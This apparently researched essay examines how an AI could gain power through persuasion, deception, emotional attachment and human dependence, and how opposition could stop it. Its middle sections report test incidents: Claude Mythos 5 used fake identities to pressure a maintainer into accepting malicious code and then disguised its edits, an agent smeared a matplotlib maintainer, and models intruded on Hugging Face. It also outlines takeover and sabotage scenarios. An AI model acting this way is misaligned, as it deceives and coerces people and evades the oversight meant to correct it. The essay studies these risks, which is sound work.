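An AI gains more influence when people rely on it as a source of information. A user who has stopped checking its answers will probably act on the next one too, whatever the subject. This trust builds slowly, and a few bad mistakes can destroy it.

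People who care about an AI could supply much of what it lacks. Without being paid, they might buy its hardware, sign contracts for it or protest when its developer wants to switch it off. Deception works faster than winning affection because it exploits the trust people already place in somebody else, such as a customer or a colleague. But the AI may lose whatever it gained as soon as someone checks.

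### Experiments on political opinions

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison of AI and human persuaders in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents demographic information about the participant. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, after which GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive with the information than without it, so the study does not establish that GPT-4 persuaded people by tailoring its arguments to them.

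A much larger set of experiments also found little benefit from tailoring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

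Giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point to its persuasiveness on average, and training a model with ten times as much compute added about 1.6 points. The final stages of training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

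The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A copy without an owner could therefore be as persuasive on cheap hardware as a leading commercial system of the previous year.

The human comparison in such experiments is sometimes weak. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le compared conversations of up to eight minutes with videos of a human advocate that lasted 30 to 60 seconds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave AI much stronger opponents. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had three weeks' notice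 and could win a £1,000 prize. AI still changed opinions more than every group did:

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, so it would probably lose much of its edge in a phone call or a meeting, where people can't take in 300 words at once.

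The effects also faded. At a follow-up a median of ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### From an opinion to a costly action

People can report a change of opinion without giving anything up. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also persuade people to act. Across two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

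The models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Factual information was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to sign. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but won signatures mainly from people who already supported it. An AI's effect on people's opinions is therefore a poor guide to what it could get them to do.

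The AI was less effective at getting people to do tedious tasks. When participants could raise money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times, those who had talked to the AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the effect was not statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. In the contest with canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

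Nobody in these experiments had to risk a job, break a rule or spend their savings. Hosting an AI against its developer's wishes might involve all three, and the helper would have to stay convinced for months while hearing other people's doubts. A persuasive effect that shrinks by 85 per cent in ten months is a poor basis for such a commitment unless the AI keeps renewing it.

Averages may also be the wrong measure, because an AI would not need to convince most people. If one person in 10,000 were willing to take a serious risk for it, conversations with a million people would produce about 100 helpers. This rate is illustrative, and experiments with a few thousand participants could hardly measure one so low.

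*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties that might help an AI escape human control, including persuasion. It rates the evidence on persuasion "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is small. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for thinking its results would hold in real use.

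### Persuasion and reliance in everyday use

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary version, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

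Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to changes of about 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation on whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month.

The chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged economic topics. But rarity explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received an argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those who received one is:

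0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets has much less effect than a sustained argument.

An AI would have more chances to influence practical decisions than political ones. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. People also ask chatbots which products to buy, how to fix a program or what to say to an employer, and often nobody argues the other side. An AI could steer such a decision by leaving out an option, without changing any belief the user already held.

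Users may not notice when an AI they rely on is wrong. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. But an AI can steer only the decisions that people bring to it, and outside auditors could detect a consistent slant by asking it the same questions repeatedly. Reliance matters most when an organisation lets the AI make the decisions itself.

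### Attachment to chatbots

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With around 800 million weekly users, this was roughly 1.2 million people, far more than an AI looking for devoted helpers would need.

The largest campaign on behalf of a model was for GPT-4o, which many users found warmer than its successors. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend or partner, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Campaigners organised petitions and posted under the hashtag #keep4o, but OpenAI went ahead.

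There is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned or directed the campaign. Users organised it, and OpenAI had shaped the personality they were defending. In April 2025 the company had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering. The flattery came partly from giving too much weight to users' approval in training. A system with no plan to gain power can therefore win people's affection because its developer rewards it for pleasing them.

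The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. The users could do little else for it because OpenAI held the only copies of its weights. People attached to a model with public weights could keep it running themselves, and no company could take it away from them.

A single insider could be more useful to an AI than thousands of petitioners. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the chatbot LaMDA, concluded that it was sentient and published his conversations with it. He also said that he had invited a lawyer to speak to it at its request. Google put him on leave and later dismissed him, and his efforts gave LaMDA no money, rights or freedom. Lemoine had chosen the questions and edited the published conversation, so the case is weak evidence that LaMDA was pursuing anything. But it does show that an employee may risk a job for a chatbot, even one much less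 capable than today's.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X, gained money and a following. Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, launched it in 2024 using a language model he had trained partly on conversations between chatbots. Its posts included crude jokes, an invented religion based on an old internet meme, and statements that it wanted money and freedom. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin as a grant.

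In October 2024 somebody unconnected with the project created GOAT, a cryptocurrency named after the religion. The account endorsed it, and the total value of the coins rose above $1 billion the following month. People also sent coins to the account's wallet, which for a time held more than $1 million worth of them. GOAT later lost more than 90 per cent of its value. By 2025 the account had around 250,000 followers.

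None of the AI-run businesses that Andon Labs has tested earned close to this much. Truth Terminal did not deceive anyone about being an AI, and much of its appeal was that it was one. The case suggests that an AI can raise a large sum by attracting attention, even if it isn't very good at any ordinary job.

But people played a large part in Truth Terminal's success. Ayrey chose the training material, vetted posts before they appeared and controlled the wallet. A stranger created the coin, and many buyers hoped to resell it at a higher price, so the amount they spent is weak evidence of how much they cared about the AI. Thousands of people have tried to make money from joke cryptocurrencies, and most of the coins have become almost worthless. An imitator would probably get much less attention, because Truth Terminal's success depended partly on novelty.

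### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI deceived strangers on its own initiative during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave several models internet access and a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which to accept. The model created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer into approving its change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

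The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that several cases came close to success and that the outcome depended on people being vigilant. Across 122 attempts at the challenge by seven models, AISI recorded 19 actions beyond the test's limits, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

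Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive people, so the test is much better evidence of spontaneous deception than GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker in 2023. Fake identities are also an easy substitute for allies, because an AI that nobody supports can use them to make it look as if several people agree with it.

The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and had not told the models to stay off other people's systems or to avoid deceiving anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. Mythos 5 was also working on the task AISI had set, and showed no sign of pursuing money or independence as goals of its own. The test is much stronger evidence about the means a model may use than about whether it would seek power for itself.

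AISI could not be sure that the model understood it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When the notes contained more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, if asked directly, that going ahead would harm someone real. But when it resumed the task, it went ahead in every sample. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

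The model often decided on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which a model persuades itself that its approach is acceptable.

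Six of the seven models in the replay experiment frequently attacked in situations where they also said an attack would harm real people. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not, but this may be partly because it suspected someone was testing it.

A similar conflict took place outside any test. An autonomous agent published an article personally attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, after he rejected its code change. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. The person who set up the agent later said anonymously that they had given it little guidance, which is hard to verify. Public criticism is one of the few forms of coercion open to an AI that starts with nothing, because damaging someone's reputation doesn't require money or authority.

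### The AI-box role plays

People worried about AI persuasion long before chatbots could hold a useful conversation. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to answer those who said they would keep a dangerous AI in a "box", connected to the outside world only by a text channel. He played the AI and had at least two hours of online chat to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper, who was confident of resisting, to let it out. He could not offer real money or favours, and the gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none.

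The first two gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, won one, lost two and then stopped.

These games were influential, but they are weak evidence about AI. There were only five, and a person played the AI in each. The gatekeepers had volunteered and knew that releasing a fictional AI would hurt nobody. Both sides also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds. A gatekeeper might have given in to draw attention to the dangers of AI, for example, a motive that would give them little reason to release a real one.

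At most, the games show that a sensible person can give in. Experiments with thousands of participants and control groups have since given much better evidence about persuasion. The original scenario has also become less relevant, since developers now routinely connect AI systems to the internet without being tricked into it.

### Suspicion and competition

Even subtle persuasion can make people suspicious. In the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues found that the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An AI that depends on long-term trust could lose its audience this way. Other experiments suggest that suspicion also weakens persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in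 correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning before a persuasive chat helped protect the participants who saw it.

But people can recognise persuasion and still change their minds. Participants who had the open conversation about basic income were far more likely than the covert group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, yet it shifted their opinions roughly ten times as much. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Suspicion may therefore do more to stop people coming back to a chatbot than to protect them during a conversation.

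An AI also has to compete with other persuaders. Opposing campaigns can rent equally capable models, and their gains may largely cancel out. People hear from friends, newspapers and employers as well, which may help explain why most of the effects in the experiments faded within months. Hackenburg and colleagues add that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for, so much of the power may go to the developers rather than the models.

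Competition protects people best on questions that many others care about. Nobody campaigns to stop a particular person from lending an AI a server. In the AISI test, the maintainer had to judge a change to an obscure piece of software while invented people urged him to accept it. An AI with no resources would have good reason to make small, private requests that attract no opposition.

### Requiring more than one person's consent

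Institutions often require several people to agree before anything important happens. A company may need two signatures for a large payment, and a law needs a majority of legislators. If an AI has a probability p of persuading each of k people independently, the chance that all of them agree is:

pᵏ

With a 10 per cent chance for each person, the AI would win over a single decision-maker one time in ten, but three together only one time in a thousand. The position is very different when the AI needs any one helper and can approach N people. Its chance of finding at least one is:

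1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If only one person in 1,000 would agree to help, an AI that approaches 1,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one who does, and an AI that approaches 5,000 has a chance of more than 99 per cent. Gaining people's trust is therefore more likely to get the AI a host, a donor or a company director than control of a bank or a government.

Neither formula accounts for people influencing one another. Colleagues who talk to each other may discover that an AI has told them different things, which makes them less likely to consent. But people tend to accept what others seem to have approved already, and Mythos 5 used its fake accounts to create that impression. Requiring several people to consent works only if someone checks that they exist and that each decided independently.

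## Human dependence: authority handed over voluntarily

An AI can use persuasion and deception to get things people would otherwise refuse it, but people already give AI systems a great deal of authority voluntarily because they want work done. A company that lets a program approve refunds, order stock and write its software has given that program a part in running the business. If owners kept widening such permissions, an AI that started with no power could become powerful without having to seize control.

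### Why people might release an AI

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala lists five reasons why an AI's creators might set it free, or even put it in charge of a major corporation: profit or competition, crime or terrorism, ethical beliefs, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation.

The pursuit of profit can lead firms to hand authority to AI through ordinary automation. According to Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, firms replace workers when a machine is cheaper, faster or more accurate. Narrow AI systems slow this down because they often need a complete redesign for each new task. Once firms have automated everything these systems can do, the remaining jobs are those that need flexibility. Building a more general AI and putting it in control therefore becomes more profitable as automation advances.

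Criminals might release an AI to do things that no company would allow. Others might think it wrong to confine a system that could have its own interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that emotional attachment to AI may lead some users to seek, on ethical grounds, to have restrictions removed. Carlsmith adds that an AI seeking more influence would have a reason to make this moral case whether or not it was sound, though he expects it will sometimes be sound.

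People may trust an AI with authority because they believe it is too weak to do harm or that its values are good. Tests are a poor guide to its values if the AI understands what the testers hope to see. Desperate people might hand over authority without either belief. Somebody close to death might free an AI they knew was dangerous if it offered a small chance of a cure.

An AI released for profit keeps an owner, a budget and customers, while one freed by a criminal or a sympathiser becomes a copy without an owner and still has to find money and hardware. Thousands of firms have a profit motive, so it is the most likely of the five motives to give an AI substantial influence.

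### The adviser nobody overrules

A company can keep the formal power to make every decision and still stop using it. In Sotala's example, no employee dares to overrule a corporation's AI adviser because of how the company treats its staff, so the AI is effectively in charge.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a probability w that the AI's latest recommendation is wrong. Overruling bad advice earns the manager 1 unit of credit. Overruling good advice costs 10 units, because the manager may be dismissed. Following bad advice costs only 1, since everyone else would have done the same, and following good advice earns nothing. Overruling is then better for the manager only if:

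w − 10(1 − w) > −w

The manager overrules the AI only when w, the probability that its advice is wrong, is above about 83 per cent. If both kinds of mistake cost the company the same, it would want the manager to overrule the AI whenever w was above 50 per cent. When w is between 50 and 83 per cent, the manager follows advice that is probably wrong. One possible remedy is to reduce the manager's penalty for wrongly overruling the AI. In this illustrative example, cutting the penalty from 10 to 3 would lead the manager to overrule the AI whenever w was above 60 per cent.

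Sotala takes the idea further in a scenario in which Google lets an AI strategy adviser guide its product launches. The advice makes the company more powerful, and its conduct becomes more questionable, but by then society cannot stop it. The AI also writes code that people find hard to understand, which quietly sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world. The first half of the scenario requires only good advice and ordinary ambition, but the sabotage requires an AI with harmful aims, or managers who want the result, as well as staff who run code they cannot check.

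### Carlsmith's chimpanzees

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to explain why people might rely on an AI they knew to be dangerous. Scientists create a new species of chimpanzee that is much more intelligent than humans, keep the animals in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean-energy technology and cancer treatments, and devise excellent military and political strategies. But they do not care about helping people, and in some circumstances would seize power to get more food and entertainment.

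At first the laboratory contains the chimpanzees well. Then a pandemic begins, and everyone knows that they could quickly design a vaccine. Their advice could also help a candidate win a Senate race, a company make a billion dollars, or an army defeat its enemies. Some people will accept the risk, and those who refuse will lose elections, customers and wars to those who accept. As more people use the chimpanzees in more ways, the chimpanzees get opportunities that nobody tested them on.

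The story assumes that the chimpanzees would take power if they could. Whether AI systems would is a separate, disputed question, and developers have far more influence over an AI's goals than the scientists have over the chimpanzees' appetites. The thought experiment is about how people behave once they have a useful but untrustworthy helper.

The argument's weakest step is from useful answers to real influence. Researchers could test a vaccine designed by the chimpanzees before giving it to anyone, and the animals would gain only their usual reward. If people can check a piece of work, they can use it without giving its author any authority. The step is more convincing for a military campaign or for running a company day to day, where checking each decision takes time and an opponent may act first.

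In other ways, people would find an AI harder to resist than the chimpanzees. A developer can run as many copies of an AI as its hardware allows, whereas a laboratory has a limited number of animals. People could also more easily forget that an AI may have desires of its own, because it is sold as subscription software.

Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect caution. Nobody will knowingly deploy a system that is too badly behaved to be useful, and safety failures are expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete to be first, but regulation and legal liability help keep their safety standards high. He is less hopeful where most of the harm falls on others. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, yet emissions remain a problem, partly because polluters do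 not bear all the harm they cause.

### Passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI works against human oversight. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions and important functions that oversight stops working, even though no system resists it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) covers both by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To stay in control, people must be able to change their goals, sense what is happening, decide what to do, act, and cope with whatever gets in the way. Any people or systems working for them must also have compatible aims. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and the AI responsible may be far less capable than a superintelligence.

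A town council could hand its housing work to an AI that collects the figures, drafts three options and carries out whichever one the councillors choose. The councillors would still vote, but they would learn about the town only from the AI's figures and choose only among its plans. If the figures were wrong, they would have no way to find out through this process. The council would lose much of its control over housing, even if the AI had no aims and served the town badly.

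The council could recover by sending someone to look at the houses. Passive loss of control becomes serious when nobody still knows how to do this, or when the AI's work is too fast or complicated for people to follow. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They consider it highly speculative that many individual cases could add up to a loss of control across society, because researchers lack methods for measuring this.

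### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how such a loss could reach a whole civilisation. They argue that people keep economies, cultures and states roughly in line with their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do it without intending to, because these institutions need human labour and thought and so tend to fail if they neglect people too badly. This second influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

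Companies make coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI replaced most workers, money would no longer go mainly to people unless governments redistributed it. Employers would have good reasons to switch, because they can copy an AI, run it day and night and avoid many of the taxes and rules that apply to human employees. People might also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer humans able to do the work.

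States have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and this gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture has also needed people to spread it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology even if it benefited nobody.

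Changes in one institution also affect the others. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than before but marginal in the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

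The argument's strength depends on whether people have political influence because they are economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Some states that live on oil revenue allow their citizens little say, which fits the argument, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Established laws and habits can apparently outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But a sufficiently capable AI might replace soldiers, officials and teachers, which oil did not do in Norway.

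*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because AI companies rely on paying customers, investors and a stable electricity supply, which an economy might not provide if most people had lost their incomes. A severe crisis could therefore slow AI progress and give people a chance to reverse course, though it would also do great harm.

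### How delegation could help an AI that seeks power

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI wanting power and without any person or machine ending up in charge. Many systems could each do their jobs as instructed and still produce a combined result that suits nobody, and people would have no single system to switch off. By contrast, when an AI gains power for itself, people can defeat its plan by stopping that AI.

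The two processes can also combine. Sotala notes that an AI which had gradually acquired a great deal of power could then find a way to make itself far more powerful. Delegation would already have given it accounts, a budget, legal cover and colleagues used to its instructions, all of which an AI starting from nothing would have to obtain. If it ran the purchasing department, its activity would also look normal to people who would be suspicious of the same activity from a stranger.

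A power-seeking AI would also have a reason to encourage dependence. It could write software that only it can easily maintain, or discourage its owner from hiring people who might replace it. Such behaviour is hard to recognise as hostile, because human contractors sometimes do the same and an AI might do it without planning to gain power.

The AI would still need people to build and power its hardware, but many years of ordinary business decisions could give it the advantage in a dispute with them.

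### A test of dependence

To judge how far delegation has gone, one can ask two questions about any system: what would it cost to do without it, and how long would that take? A simple measure of the cost is the work that goes undone in the meantime:

D = Σ (W − Aₜ)

Here W is the work an organisation needs each month, Aₜ is the work it could do without the system in month t, and the sum runs until Aₜ equals W.

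A software firm might use AI to write 90 per cent of its code. It needs as much work each month as 100 engineers could do unaided, but it employs only 20, who direct and check the AI. If it lost the AI, it would be 80 engineers short. If it could hire ten a month, and each needed three months to learn the code before contributing anything, the firm would take ten months to return to full strength. By then it would have lost 520 person-months of work, more than five months of its normal output.

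The outcome changes a great deal with the alternatives available:

| How the firm replaces its AI | Time to recover | Work lost (person-months) |
|---|---|---|
| It switches to another company's model | 2 weeks | 40 |
| It never cut its staff, and its 100 engineers work at half speed while they get back into practice | 2 months | 100 |
| It has 20 engineers and hires 80 more | 10 months | 520 |
| It hires 80 more, but the code is so hard to follow that they need six months to learn it | 13 months | 760 |

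AI writes 90 per cent of the code in every row, so this percentage is a poor measure of dependence. The firm depends heavily on AI in general, but only slightly on any particular model as long as it can rent another. An individual AI can exploit only the firm's dependence on that particular model, unless the alternatives fail at the same time or side with it. Gradual disempowerment is mainly about dependence on AI in general.

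The calculation also assumes that only one firm loses its AI. If every firm did, they would all compete for the same programmers, and each would hire far fewer than ten a month.

An organisation can depend heavily on something that has no authority over it, as a hospital depends on water. The test therefore needs a third question about what the system can decide without anyone's approval. An AI has substantial power over an organisation when it makes important decisions and the organisation cannot remove it without serious harm to itself.

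### How much people delegate now

Anthropic nearly matches the firm in the example. Claude writes 90 per cent of the company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The figure comes from the document Anthropic published ahead of its stock-market flotation. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) also covers the document.

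People are also delegating research to AI. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from almost none in February. About 90 per cent of the work involved some collaboration with Claude, and roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering.

Anthropic defines Claude as "leading" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction, while people still supervise. In "collaboration", Claude does large pieces of the work under close human direction. Neither term means that Claude chooses what to research, approves the release of a model or controls the budget. Similarly, a speechwriter may write every word a minister says and have no say in policy, though some speechwriters do gain influence over it.

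The figures don't show how often people reject Claude's work or which actions it can take without permission, both of which would help measure its authority. The number of agents suggests that Claude has some authority, because people cannot closely follow 30,000 of them. Anthropic uses monitoring systems to detect misbehaviour and has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Unlike most firms, it owns the model it relies on, so no supplier can withdraw it. Anthropic would lose Claude's labour mainly by choosing to stop using it, perhaps after finding that something was wrong.

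Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Places that adopt AI late will keep more people who can work without it. But these figures don't measure how heavily people rely on AI, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who lets an agent run a business.

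Personal agents such as Meta's Muse can do more than chatbots because they act through accounts that their users connect. An agent that can send its owner's money has much more authority than one that can only read their email, so access and permissions are a better guide to an AI's authority than its number of users. Bengio and colleagues add a third measure, how critical the systems it works with are. By these measures, one agent running part of a power grid could matter more than a million agents that book restaurants.

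### Whether people can take authority back

Permissions are usually easy to revoke in principle. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, do not discuss revocation directly, but their view of how technology spreads gives some reason for optimism. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They see institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform.

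They also describe "a growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Running a company or a ministry is mostly open-ended work. If the gap persists, organisations will probably be slow to hand over their most important decisions, and will have time to notice mistakes and withdraw permissions.

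But a slow change is not necessarily reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology in their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Electricity took decades to spread, and no modern country could now give it up. An institution that needs ten years to build AI into its work may need as long to remove it.

Competition can make removing an AI even harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies that require strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI more freedom. Every firm in an industry might prefer to restore human decision-making but be unwilling to go first. A law that applied to all of them would solve this problem within one country, as drug regulation does, but foreign competitors might ignore it.

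Organisations can also prepare to reverse their dependence on AI. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too much on AI. The software firm could go further and keep 60 engineers instead of 20. If it then lost its AI, it would recover in six months and lose 180 person-months of work instead of 520. But the 40 extra engineers would cost 480 person-months of wages every year, and would save 340 person-months of work each time the AI failed.

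Even if a month of lost work costs the firm ten times a month's wages, keeping the extra engineers, who contribute nothing else, pays only if the firm expects to lose its AI more often than about once every seven years. A firm that expected this to happen once in 20 years would do better to let them go, and so would its competitors. Each firm's decision would be sensible on its own, but if the AI they all used had to be shut down, few experienced programmers would be left for any of them to hire.

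## Opposition: detection, correction and rival systems

An AI that had spent years gaining money, permissions and helpers could still lose them all quickly if its operator noticed what it was doing. The fourth premise of the general argument is that the AI suffers no such loss before its influence is substantial. Carlsmith uses the word *correction* for cases where people notice that an AI is gaining power in unintended ways and stop it. A laboratory that saw a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet could easily shut it down, but removing an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be far harder.

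### Ability and opposition

Carlsmith argues that success would depend on the strength of the opposition as well as on the AI's own ability. A formula that economists use for contests makes the point:

p = A / (A + B)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, A is its strength, and B is the combined strength of everyone who opposes it. If A is 1 and B is 9, the AI has a 10 per cent chance. If A grows tenfold while B stays the same, the chance rises to about 53 per cent. If B grows tenfold too, it goes back to 10 per cent.

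Some accounts of AI takeover make the AI more capable without also strengthening the defences against it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) makes this criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. In the book's story, a superhuman AI called Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation.

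Carlsmith expects future opponents to be much better at detecting and resisting AI misbehaviour, partly because they will have AI of their own. This might include narrow software with no goals and agents that behave well in at least some settings. Outperforming the best individual worker would not be enough for an AI to defeat the best organisations equipped with the best technology.

During an internal test of their cyber abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face used an openly available model from the Chinese firm Z.ai in its defence. One of the intruding models was an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the defenders apparently did not need the most advanced AI. But the models'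 goal was to complete a test, and an AI trying to remain hidden might have behaved differently.

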